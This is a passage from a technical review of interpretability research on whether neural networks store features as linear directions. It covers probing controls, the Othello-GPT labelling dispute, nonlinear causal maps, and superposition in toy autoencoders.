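### Imperfect alignment

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) track alignment throughout training in a network simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a square or a circle, coloured red or blue. They measure the vector from the average circle to the average square separately for red and blue inputs. The alignment score, α, is the cosine between these two vectors.

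Write shape as s = ±1 and colour as c = ±1. Apart from a constant, the average activation of each class is then s·S + c·C + s·c·I. S and C are vectors for shape and colour, and I is an interaction vector, which distinguishes red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. Yang and colleagues assume that the three are perpendicular. The shape vector is 2(S + I) among red inputs and 2(S − I) among blue ones, so

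α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = |I|²/|S|².

α is 1 without an interaction, 0 if the interaction is as strong as the shape vector, and −1 if only the interaction remains. The four-level example is the last case, with country in place of shape and food in place of colour. Adding a country moves x from 3 to 1 if the text mentions a food, and from −3 to −1 if it does not, so the two country vectors point in opposite directions.

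For a two-layer network without nonlinearities, Yang and colleagues prove that training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_X·ν_Y)) / (1 + √(ν_X·ν_Y)),

where ν_X and ν_Y are the same ratio measured in the inputs and in the training targets. An ordinary classifier has a separate target for each concept, which makes ν_Y zero and the final alignment perfect. Next-token prediction gives no such guarantee. With ν_X = 1 and ν_Y = 0.25, for example, α ends at one third. Greater depth improves the final alignment if the targets are better aligned than the inputs.

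In ReLU networks, alignment depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. Even with ν_Y = 0, alignment in the theory's pure ReLU case is perfect only if ν_X is at most 1, meaning the interaction is no stronger in the input than the concept itself. As ν_X grows without limit, α before the ReLU approaches −1. A network can approach that extreme only if its input contains almost no linear trace of the concept. BlueDot's puzzle network did not meet this condition, since a linear probe could read country one layer earlier.

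The results for nonlinear networks assume two layers and infinitely many neurons, but some of the theory's predictions hold up in real models. Yang and colleagues prove that a ReLU never strengthens alignment and usually weakens it. They tested a similar prediction on Gemma 4, a language model with a smoother nonlinearity, by replacing the nonlinearity in its last MLP with the identity function. Alignment rose for all 18 translation concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish. In small image networks, alignment improved with depth, as predicted, but did not become perfect, and in one convolutional network it levelled off well below 1.

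A feature can be imperfectly aligned and still be linearly encoded. As long as S is not zero, a weighted sum along S separates squares from circles in both colours, because C and I are perpendicular to S, though noise can blur the separation if S is small. Imperfect alignment does make a probe generalise less well. For a shape probe trained only on red inputs and tested on blue ones, Yang and colleagues estimate the error rate as Φ(−α·r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is half the distance between the blue class averages divided by the spread of the probe's scores on blue inputs. With r = 2, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

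The same formula helps explain another advantage that Elhage and colleagues see in directions. If a feature has the same direction everywhere, later weights that learn to use it in some contexts will also work in contexts that training never covered. This favours aligned features, but a linear probe fitted on all the contexts can still read the features at many values of α below 1. The evidence from Yang and colleagues is therefore much stronger against perfectly parallel vectors than against linear encodings.

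### Linear connections in transformers

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture of transformers makes linear storage necessary. The unembedding is a matrix, and attention applies another fixed matrix to the information from each position, although it computes the weight on each position nonlinearly. The paper calls both matrices linear interfaces, and its main theorem states that any "communicable" feature passing through such an interface occupies the same subspace in every context.

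For the proof, let h be the activation and W the matrix of the interface. A communicable feature must occur in more than one context, and there must be a fixed list of weights φ such that φ·(Wh) gives the feature's value in every context. This equals w·h, where w = Wᵀφ. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, then w·h is the same in both, so the two activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The part of the activation that carries the feature to this readout therefore lies along w, which depends on the model's weights and not on the context.

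But if φ exists, a linear readout already exists. The theorem thus shows that if a weighted sum recovers a feature, it does so from a fixed direction. In the four-level example, no φ recovers country, so country is not communicable and the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not rule out a second, nonlinear copy of a communicable feature in the dimensions perpendicular to w.

So it matters whether the features a model needs have to be communicable. Saurez and colleagues give a plausible reason to think they do at the unembedding. A model might have 50,000 tokens but only 4,000 dimensions, so the tokens cannot all have perpendicular vectors. It is efficient to build each token's vector from a smaller set of shared feature directions, since tokens have many attributes in common and only a few attributes matter in any one context. A token's score is then a sum of linear readouts,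 one for each of its features. Like the argument from Elhage and colleagues, this one is about efficiency, but it does give a reason to expect the features that distinguish one next token from another to be linear by the last layer.

Attention gives a weaker reason, because its matrix can move a feature without decoding it. If attention takes everything from one position, it can copy a magnitude code intact for a later MLP to decode. But averaging over positions can corrupt the code. If neither of two positions holds a country, x might be −3 at one and 3 at the other. Taking half from each gives 0, which is closer to the levels for texts with a country than to those for texts without one. A feature stored along a direction would have averaged correctly.

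Transformers also normalise the activation before most modules read it, dividing it by a measure of its spread. Saurez and colleagues prove that a feature's direction stays the same in every context after this step, but its size can change. If the divisor varies more than threefold between texts, a component of size 3 in one text can end up smaller than a component of size 1 in another. Averaging and normalisation therefore somewhat disfavour magnitude codes in transformers, though neither rules them out. Saurez and colleagues exempt features that act through the nonlinear choice of where to attend.

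They also checked whether real models use the directions their theory predicts. They took the vector for a word such as "France" and used it to classify phrases that imply the word without containing it. In LLaMA3-8B, the best single attention head was 83% accurate on five countries and 52% on six emotions. This is good evidence that a word and the phrases that imply it share a direction, at least for countries, but other explanations of linear storage also predict this.

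### A transformer with a nonlinear output head

Changing the readout is a better test of whether it causes models to store features as directions. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, ignoring multiples of 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is 1 more than 97. They replaced the usual linear unembedding with an MLP, so the model could decode its final hidden state nonlinearly. They also trained a linear probe to predict the answer from the same hidden states, and blocked its gradients from reaching the transformer so that the probe could not influence what the transformer learned.

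The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while the linear probe reached about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the hidden state contained some linear information about the answer, but far less than the MLP could extract.

Earlier work found that transformers often solve modular arithmetic by placing numbers around circles, an arrangement known as Fourier structure, so that arithmetic becomes rotation. This works for division too, because every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and dividing two powers subtracts their exponents. In the run where the probe failed, Saurez and colleagues found no circles in the model's number vectors. Some runs from other random starting points developed circles, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Saurez and colleagues do not report how many runs did and did not develop circles.

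The training was unaided because the loss did not prescribe any form of storage, so the result shows that gradient descent on a standard prediction loss does not always make the answer linearly readable. Jiang and colleagues had described linear structure as an architecture-independent by-product of learning probabilities, and Saurez and colleagues present their experiment as a challenge to that view. The experiment limits the claim but doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that the model takes a dot product at its output.

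A linear head that gives the right answer 95% of the time is itself a linear readout with 95% accuracy, so one hardly needs an experiment to show that the answer is linearly readable. Replacing the linear head with an MLP removes that guarantee, but it does not push the model towards nonlinear storage. The runs with circles suggest that something else can favour a linearly readable answer even when the head does not require one. This is most likely the task, since rotation is a convenient way to divide.

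The probe score may also be low because the transformer left part of the division to the MLP. If the hidden state held a and b, each along its own directions, the nonlinear MLP could compute the answer from them even though a linear probe for the answer would fail. The answer would be present only in the sense that a large enough probe could compute it, and everything the transformer had stored would be linear. Probing the hidden state for a and b separately would help distinguish the two cases. Until someone does this, the experiment is better evidence that a linear readout forces the answer into linear form than that transformers without a linear readout store finished features nonlinearly.

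### Where a linear readout matters

The MLP head also ends in a weighted sum, so its own last hidden layer must hold the answer in a linearly readable form. By adding the head, Saurez and colleagues moved this requirement slightly further along the network. In any classifier whose output scores are weighted sums, only the last hidden layer has to store the output features linearly. One layer earlier, the network can still use a nonlinear step to decode them, as BlueDot's network does for country. Features used only as intermediate results need not be linear at any particular layer, as long as later layers can use them.

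In a transformer, every attention module and MLP begins by taking weighted sums of the normalised residual stream, and whatever an early layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose ten later modules need a feature that an early layer has stored nonlinearly. Either each of the ten uses neurons to decode it, or one module decodes it and adds a linear copy to the stream, where a linear probe can find it from then on. Training should therefore favour directions most for features that many modules use, and least for a feature that one MLP writes and only the next one reads.

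Even where an ordinary network can use a nonlinear encoding, it won't necessarily learn one. The ReLU theory suggests that a feature that arrives along a clean direction tends to keep one, and a magnitude code requires extra neurons to encode and decode. Training would therefore need some offsetting benefit to favour a magnitude code. The most obvious benefit is saving dimensions when they are scarce, although superposition is another way to cope with that shortage.

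### Simplicity bias

There is good evidence that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. This would give a more general explanation for why networks store features as directions, if a direction is the simplest way to store a feature. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why many networks learn in stages, with long plateaus in the loss between sudden improvements. They call a solution simple if a network with few hidden units could compute the same function, where the units are neurons in an ordinary layer and attention heads in an attention layer.

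Part of their explanation is that two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for much of its training. The other part is that some patterns grow much faster than others. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, each pattern linking inputs to outputs grows exponentially, at a rate set by its strength in the data. Suppose the weights start at about 0.0001 and the second-strongest pattern is half as strong as the first. When the first has grown to about 1, the second is only about 0.01. The network learns the first pattern, improves little for a while, and then learns the next. ReLU networks similarly learn functions with more and more kinks.

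This kind of simplicity is a property of the function from input to output, and networks with different internal encodings can compute the same function. One network might store food and country along separate directions, while another stores both on the four-level axis. If their answers match on every text, they compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions does not favour either encoding.

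Counting neurons doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on which ones are included. At the layer that stores the two features, the nonlinear encoding is simpler, since the magnitude code can fit both into one neuron (with a constant added to x to keep it positive), whereas separate directions need two. If the count also includes the neurons that write and read the code, the linear encoding is simpler. A bias towards linear storage would require gradient descent to prefer the linear version among networks that compute the same function. Yang and colleagues come closer to addressing that question because they track the internal vectors, and in their theory the outcome depends on the inputs, the targets and the nonlinearity.

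## How linear trained networks prove to be when measured

Theory gives good reasons to expect linear storage in some layers and weaker reasons in others, so researchers have to measure trained networks to find out how common nonlinear storage is. Unlike the entrants in BlueDot's puzzle, they have to choose the features and the layer themselves, and a bad choice can make an encoding look more or less linear than it is.

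### Checking a gap between probes

A nonlinear probe can beat a linear one by performing a computation that the network never performed. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) gives an example. It probes the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for spatial relations. In the early layers, a small neural network found more spatial information than a linear probe did, scoring 0.214 at the second layer. But the same kind of network scored 0.218 when it received a list of the caption's words instead of CLIP's activations. The score at the second layer is therefore weak evidence of how CLIP stores spatial relations. By the tenth layer, the small network's advantage over the linear probe had disappeared.

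Another control is to train the same probes on meaningless labels. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for a word's identity and its inflection (its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense). They then gave each distinct word form a random label and retrained the probes. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. For English inflection, linear probes were at least 90% accurate at nearly every layer, with selectivity of about 0.4 to 0.6. Nonlinear probes were slightly more accurate than linear ones on word identity at most depths, but their selectivity was lower on average for both properties. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that part of the extra accuracy was memorisation.

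Selectivity is a poor guide to whether an encoding is linear, though. Suppose a linear probe is 95% accurate on the real labels and 45% accurate on the random ones. A more flexible probe can gain at most 5 points on the real labels but up to 55 on the random ones. Its selectivity will probably be lower than the linear probe's, even if its gain on the real labels comes entirely from a nonlinear encoding.

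A more informative control is to apply both probes to a copy of the network with random weights. Such a copy preserves much of the input, so a probe that computes the feature itself should also succeed on the copy. This control was important in the best-known dispute about a nonlinear encoding.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The network received the moves but never the board, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

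To find out whether their Othello network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes were 79.6% accurate, compared with 73.3% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reached 98.3%, compared with 74.6% on random weights, so the nonlinear probes were not simply working out the board from the moves.

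Li and colleagues also ran a causal test. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Given those labels, they reasonably concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe was then 99.6% accurate. With the original labels, their best linear probe was 75.0% accurate and their best nonlinear probe 98.7%.

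The linear directions also worked in a causal test. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer. The network's list of legal moves for the altered board then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the earlier gradient method and 2.7 with no intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with such labels also succeed on separately trained networks, even one with a single layer.

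The labels make such a difference because colour is a product. Write m = +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not, and p = +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = m·p.

The "mine" direction corresponds to black on half the turns and white on the other half, so its contributions to a linear probe for colour cancel out. Country cancels out in the same way on BlueDot's food axis.

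A linear probe can still identify which squares are empty. On average over a game, slightly under half of the squares are empty. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be about 74% accurate. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0%, which is barely higher, so their linear probe had learned almost nothing about colour.

A failed linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong feature. In Othello, a better feature is whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The rules treat the two colours alike, so finding the legal moves requires this information but not absolute colour. A failed probe for country in BlueDot's network can't be explained this way, because the network has to output country itself.

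One can also create a gap between probes on purpose through the choice of label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tests subject-verb agreement in three small language models. It fits separate linear probes to the subject and verb, then uses their scores to predict whether the two words agree in number. They agree if both are singular or both are plural, so the label is again a product. A weighted sum of the scores had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, while a probe that multiplies two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. Both started from the outputs of linear probes, so this gap of 17 to 20 points reflects the choice of label and is not evidence that the models store number nonlinearly.

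### Causal tests with flexible maps

In Othello-GPT, changing the activations through the nonlinear probe worked almost as well as adding a vector. So a successful intervention shows that the network uses the information, but not that its encoding has the same form as the probe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the method is flexible enough, a successful intervention may not even show that the network uses the information.

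They study a common way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". One possible algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other name. To test whether the network does this, a researcher uses an invertible map to translate its activation into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the repeated name. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another sentence, translates the result back into an activation and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

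A network can fail the test if the map has to be linear. Without that restriction, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will align any given network with any given algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from the activation and compute the repeated name itself. When it converts the result back into an activation, it can choose one that leads to the required answer. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

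In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach a score of 100% on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about names or sentences. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task.

A linear map can miss a nonlinear encoding, but an unrestricted map can find one anywhere. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. But they found that simpler maps became enough as training went on, so the complexity a map needs carries some information about what the network has learned.

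A claim about a nonlinear encoding is much more convincing if it specifies a simple form, such as distance from the centre of a plane. The prize-winning entrant's intervention on BlueDot's network meets this standard because it moved activations within a single plane, so the method itself could contribute little to computing country.

### Linear probes on random features

Linear probes are less prone to this problem but not immune. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave an untrained network 32 bits as input, and a linear probe read one of them from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. A wide layer of random units can expand its input into a nonlinear representation rich enough for a linear probe to succeed.

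*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* proposes to measure how much of the activation the probed features account for, as well as how well one can read them. A normal probe predicts the features z from the activation f. Reverse predictivity turns this around, using the best linear prediction of f from z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖².

Here W and μ are the weights and constants that minimize the prediction error, and E is the average over inputs. The result is the fraction of the activation's variance that the features explain linearly. It is 1 if the activation consists only of the features along fixed directions, and close to 0 if nearly all the variation is unrelated to the features.

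A simulation with two known features shows how far linear probe accuracy and reverse predictivity can diverge. Fixed random cosine functions turned the two features into 256 inputs for a ReLU network 1,024 units wide. Even when the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered the features almost perfectly, but reverse predictivity was only about 0.2. The researchers then trained the network to report the features through a linear readout, with and without weight decay. The probe's R², the share of the features' variance that it predicts, was 1.000 in both cases, but reverse predictivity was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without.

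The proposed explanation is that reading a feature from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, which weight decay penalises. The network can keep the readout weights small by giving the features more of the activation's variance. The simulation shows that weight decay can make linear features dominate a layer, but it doesn't show that weight decay makes features linear, because the task already required a linear readout.

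The same researchers applied the measure to six pretrained vision transformers, using computer-generated drawings of people and animals in known positions. For one of them, DINOv3-B/16, a linear probe predicted the positions with an R² of 0.88, but reverse predictivity was only 0.18. With random weights, it was 0.02.

A low reverse predictivity is partly unavoidable, because twelve position coordinates can explain variation in at most twelve dimensions. The score cannot exceed the share of variance in the twelve directions where the activation varies most. In one of the two drawing styles that share was 0.61, and the model scored 0.21, about 35% of the maximum. The random network reached 5% of the maximum. Across all the models and datasets tested, including photographs of faces, the known features never explained more than 53% of the variance they could have.

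The rest is not necessarily nonlinear. Suppose a network stores 100 independent features along perpendicular directions, and a researcher knows two of them. Those two each have variance 1 and the other 98 each have variance 4, for a total of 394. The known features explain 2/394 of the variance, while the best pair of directions would explain 8/394. The network therefore gets only a quarter of the attainable score, even though it stores every feature linearly.

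Trained networks do have such imbalances. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report an easy feature, the value of one input bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits is odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor measure of how much the network depends on it. Either a curved encoding or other linear features would lower reverse predictivity, and the measure cannot distinguish between them. The vision results show that the probed features do not dominate these models, but they do not show how the models encode everything else.

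### How often only a nonlinear probe succeeds

The most useful figure for judging a planted model would be the share of features in ordinary networks that a nonlinear probe can read but a linear probe cannot. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a figure of 5 of 72 cases, or 7%, which measures something else, although it looks like this share.

The study concerns function vectors, directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. It covers twelve tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the first letter of a word, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf tried to read the answer from the model's intermediate layers. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's unembedding to an earlier layer. It counts as successful if the right answer is among the ten highest-scoring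 tokens more than 10% of the time.

The logit lens succeeded in 61 cases, and in one more after a correction that rescales and shifts each entry of the activation. In five of the remaining ten, only a small neural network could read the answer, and in the other five, every method failed.

The five cases do not show that the answer had a nonlinear encoding, because a linear probe fitted to the answer might have succeeded in all of them. Neither of the simpler methods is such a probe. The unembedding uses directions suited to the last layer, and an earlier layer might store the answer along very different directions. Rescaling the entries separately cannot, in general, correct for that difference.

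One of the five, first letters in an instruction-tuned Llama model, is also the case where the corrected logit lens passed the threshold. The most striking case is first letters in an instruction-tuned Gemma model, where the neural network had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, against 8% for the logit lens and 35% for a control network trained on shuffled answers. Fitting a linear probe to the same layer would be an easy way to check whether this encoding is nonlinear.

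Without its shuffled control, the study would have counted six more successes. When the task was to name an object's colour, the neural networks had the right answer in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time. But every network did at least as well with shuffled answers, because there are so few common colours.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared fitted linear probes with nonlinear ones more broadly, on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The questions ranged from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence implies another. Using activations from Gemma-2-9B, the paper tested logistic regression, with and without first reducing the number of dimensions, against nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Plain logistic regression most often had the highest AUC. Nonlinear probes are therefore unlikely to have a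 large advantage on many datasets, but we can't tell from a count of wins how many datasets only a nonlinear probe could handle.

These probes had at most 1,024 training examples, which may put flexible probes at a disadvantage. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) suggests that more data can help them. On a set of 565 examples about misconceptions, a small neural network did worse than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a set of 15,384 examples with different labels, it did better in all 12, but by only 0.007 to 0.032 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

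Other gaps between linear and nonlinear probes in language models are similarly small. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a medical answer is true. The nonlinear probe's AUC was 0.037 higher than the linear probe's on average, and the two probes' uncertainty ranges overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions.

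*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts and flagged one as nonlinear if a neural network beat a linear probe by at least 0.03 in AUC. Six concepts were flagged in both Llama and Gemma, but the paper also reports that the linear probe did better on two of them, so at most four of those flags can be right. On the other four, which include toxicity and film-review sentiment, linear probes had an average AUC between 0.7 and 0.9. Some nonlinear information may be present, but these results are very different from those for BlueDot's network, where the linear probe was at chance and the nonlinear one was nearly perfect.

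The gap between linear and nonlinear probes is larger in some vision models. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports probe accuracies on images of simple shapes that vary in several attributes. When the training data covered 93% of the attribute combinations, a linear probe on DINO ResNet-50 was 80% accurate and a nonlinear probe 92%. On CLIP ViT-Large, the figures were 76% and 84%. These results lack the random-weights control that made the Othello comparison informative, so the probes may have supplied some of the nonlinear computation. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the language-model findings hold for every kind of network.

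### What the counts can establish

These comparisons make it fairly safe to conclude that, in language models of a few billion parameters, a linear probe usually recovers most of what a small nonlinear probe can about properties that people can label. If a linear probe performs at chance on such a property and a nonlinear one is near perfect, researchers should first suspect a problem with the label or the probe.

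The comparisons do not measure what share of all features are encoded nonlinearly, because nobody has a list of a model's features to sample at random. Researchers test the properties they think of and can get labels for. If earlier successes with linear probes influenced that choice, the sample favours linear features. Badly chosen labels bias the results towards nonlinear ones, as labelling by absolute colour did in Othello.

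Even if a random sample of 113 features contained no nonlinear encodings, the rest of the model could still have some. If 2.6% of all its features were encoded nonlinearly, a random sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing none, since 0.974¹¹³ ≈ 0.05. In a model with 10,000 features, 2.6% would be 260 features.

The results also depend on which layers are tested. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where their ordinary probes worked best, and Agarwal chose layers in a similar way. Testing only the best layer for linear probes would have missed the planted encoding in BlueDot's network, because country is encoded linearly in the layers on either side of it.

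## What networks do with more features than dimensions

Tests on language models cannot count features that nobody thought to label. Researchers can instead train a small network in conditions where an unusual encoding should help, and see which encoding it learns. The condition usually proposed is a shortage of dimensions. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so a network with more than m features must drop some, let their directions overlap, or store them in some other form.

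### A small network with too many features

Elhage and colleagues studied this choice in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then back into n:

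h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the transpose Wᵀ reads the features out along the same directions. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The loss does not mention directions, so gradient descent determines how the features share the m dimensions.

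With five features and two dimensions, what the network stores depends on how sparse the features are. If every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU at the output, the network doesn't benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

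If a feature is absent, its output should be 0, but any active feature with an overlapping direction raises or lowers it. The ReLU completely removes this interference when it is negative, so features with opposite directions cause no error in each other's outputs when only one feature is active. Neighbours in the pentagon overlap positively, with a cosine of 0.31, so they raise each other's outputs. The network cancels this increase with a small negative bias, and lengthens its direction vectors to compensate for the bias lowering the outputs of active features.

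None of this helps when several features are active together, because the interference then distorts values that should be nonzero. Sparse features are rarely active together. With five independent features, at most one is active in 74% of inputs at 80% sparsity and in 92% at 90% sparsity.

Antipodal pairs also form in larger networks. In a version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network used about half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsities, because it had arranged the features in pairs. At other sparsities it formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers thought there was a good chance these neat shapes were at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

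### The antipodal pair

Suppose a network stores two features on one axis, A as +1 and B as −1. Each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, so the value on the axis is x = A − B. ReLU(x) gives A and ReLU(−x) gives B, except when both are active. In that case x is 0, the same as when both are absent, so the network detects neither.

If two features are independent and each is active with probability p, both are active in p² of inputs. That is 0.25% of inputs if each is active 5% of the time, and 25% if each is active half the time.

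Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare the pair with the alternative of storing A and always answering 0 for B. The total squared error is 2p² for the pair and p for the alternative, so the pair is better when p is below one half. They note that guessing B's average instead of 0 reduces the alternative's error to p(1 − p), so the pair is then better only when p is below one third. A more elaborate decoder can do better than the two ReLUs by giving each feature's probability, instead of 0, when x is 0. But when p is one half, even the best decoder leaves the pair with an error of 0.25, the same as storing one feature and guessing the other's average.

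Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between dropping a feature and pairing it with another as sparsity or relative importance changes. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features, one dimension and no biases, and found another solution. When both features are important and often active, the network can give them the same direction, so that it stores only their sum and returns their average as the value of each.

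Whether the antipodal pair counts as a nonlinear encoding depends on how one scores the readout. Shi and colleagues use R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout predicts. At p = 0.05 the ReLU reaches 0.95, while the best weighted sum reaches only 0.5, however rare the features are. The weighted sum does badly because B's activity lowers the score for A, which should stay at its value for an empty input.

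For a yes-or-no feature, though, comparing x with a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for A whenever the ReLU does. A linear probe for A has an AUC of 1 − p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.976 for features active 5% of the time (p = 0.05). The antipodal pair is therefore a linear encoding for probing purposes, with some errors due to collisions. By contrast, the linear probe for country has an AUC of 0.5 on the four-level axis that resembles BlueDot's encoding.

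### Compressing two numbers into one

The toy network could hardly have learned a magnitude code, because it has only one ReLU neuron to read each feature, and reading such a code takes at least two. The experiment shows how a network represents features when it has too few dimensions and only one step to decode them. It can't show that networks with more layers avoid other codes.

The nonlinear compression scheme by Elhage and colleagues, which packs two numbers into one by rounding the first to a multiple of one third, belongs to that wider class. They doubted that networks use such schemes, partly because they believed superposition handles sparse features better.

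A calculation for this small case supports that belief. The table gives the total mean squared error for two independent numbers stored in one dimension, assuming the scheme's jumps are perfect. Each active number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Code | Both numbers always active | Each active 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Store one number, guess the other's average | 0.083 | 0.016 |
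| Antipodal pair read by two ReLUs | 0.333 | 0.00083 |
| Nonlinear compression with thirds | 0.0093 | 0.00092 |

For numbers that are always active, the pair is much worse than dropping one of them, and nonlinear compression is by far the best. When they are active 5% of the time, the pair is slightly better than the compression scheme, even though it needs only two neurons to read and none to write. Finer rounding would put the compression scheme ahead again, but it needs steeper slopes and more neurons. Nonlinear compression is therefore the better choice when features are often active, dimensions are very scarce, and neurons are plentiful. When features are rare, overlapping directions do about as well with a fraction of the neurons.

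Elhage and colleagues also thought such a scheme would not fundamentally prevent interpretability. Researchers could treat the directions it uses as linear features and work out the compression like any other part of the network. The exception would be a network that did complicated computation without ever decompressing its features, which they considered unlikely.

Garg and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that a network gains much from packing features too tightly for linear readouts. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs for a decoder to recover any combination of at most k active features out of m. The number is roughly proportional to k·log(m/k) for an unrestricted decoder, and roughly k² times a logarithmic factor for a linear decoder, which computes weighted sums. At widths between these two, the layer contains all the features, stored by addition, but linear readouts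 cannot recover them all reliably.

Garg and colleagues also prove that giving each readout a bias and a nonlinearity such as a ReLU does not significantly change the linear limit. But that is all a neuron in the next layer can do. Features in the range between the two limits are thus of little use to the network until it has spent further layers on decoding them. (The bounds cover the worst case, and a network that tolerates occasional errors can pack its features more tightly.)

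### Features that occur together

The main toy experiments use independent features, but words in real text are not independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on correlated features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They call a set of features superposed if every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set and some decoder recovers each feature with an R² close to 1. A feature is in linear superposition if a weighted sum is enough to recover it, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

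In their simplest experiment, twelve yes-or-no features stand for the months. Each input starts from a random point on a circle, and months near that point are more likely to be active. With the paper's default settings, a month is active 95% of the time when the point falls on it, 62% when the point is two months away, and less than 0.1% when the point is opposite. The researchers varied the number of dimensions and compared the ReLU network with one that had no ReLU:

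| Dimensions | What the ReLU network learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | The months around a circle, as in the network without a ReLU |
| 6 to 10 | Antipodal pairs |
| 12 | A perpendicular direction for each month |

Six is the smallest number of dimensions that can hold twelve features in antipodal pairs. The network forms these pairs even though the months are hardly sparse, with each active in about 36% of inputs under those settings. It pairs months that rarely occur together. Two opposite months are both active in only about 0.5% of inputs, whereas independent features that common would coincide in 13%. An antipodal pair fails only when both its features are active, so negative correlation can protect it as well as sparsity can.

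In the circular arrangement, overlap between directions is useful. If June is active, May and July probably are too, so June's overlap with them usually makes their reconstructed values more accurate. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It lets the network reconstruct many features from a few shared directions, without a ReLU to remove the interference.

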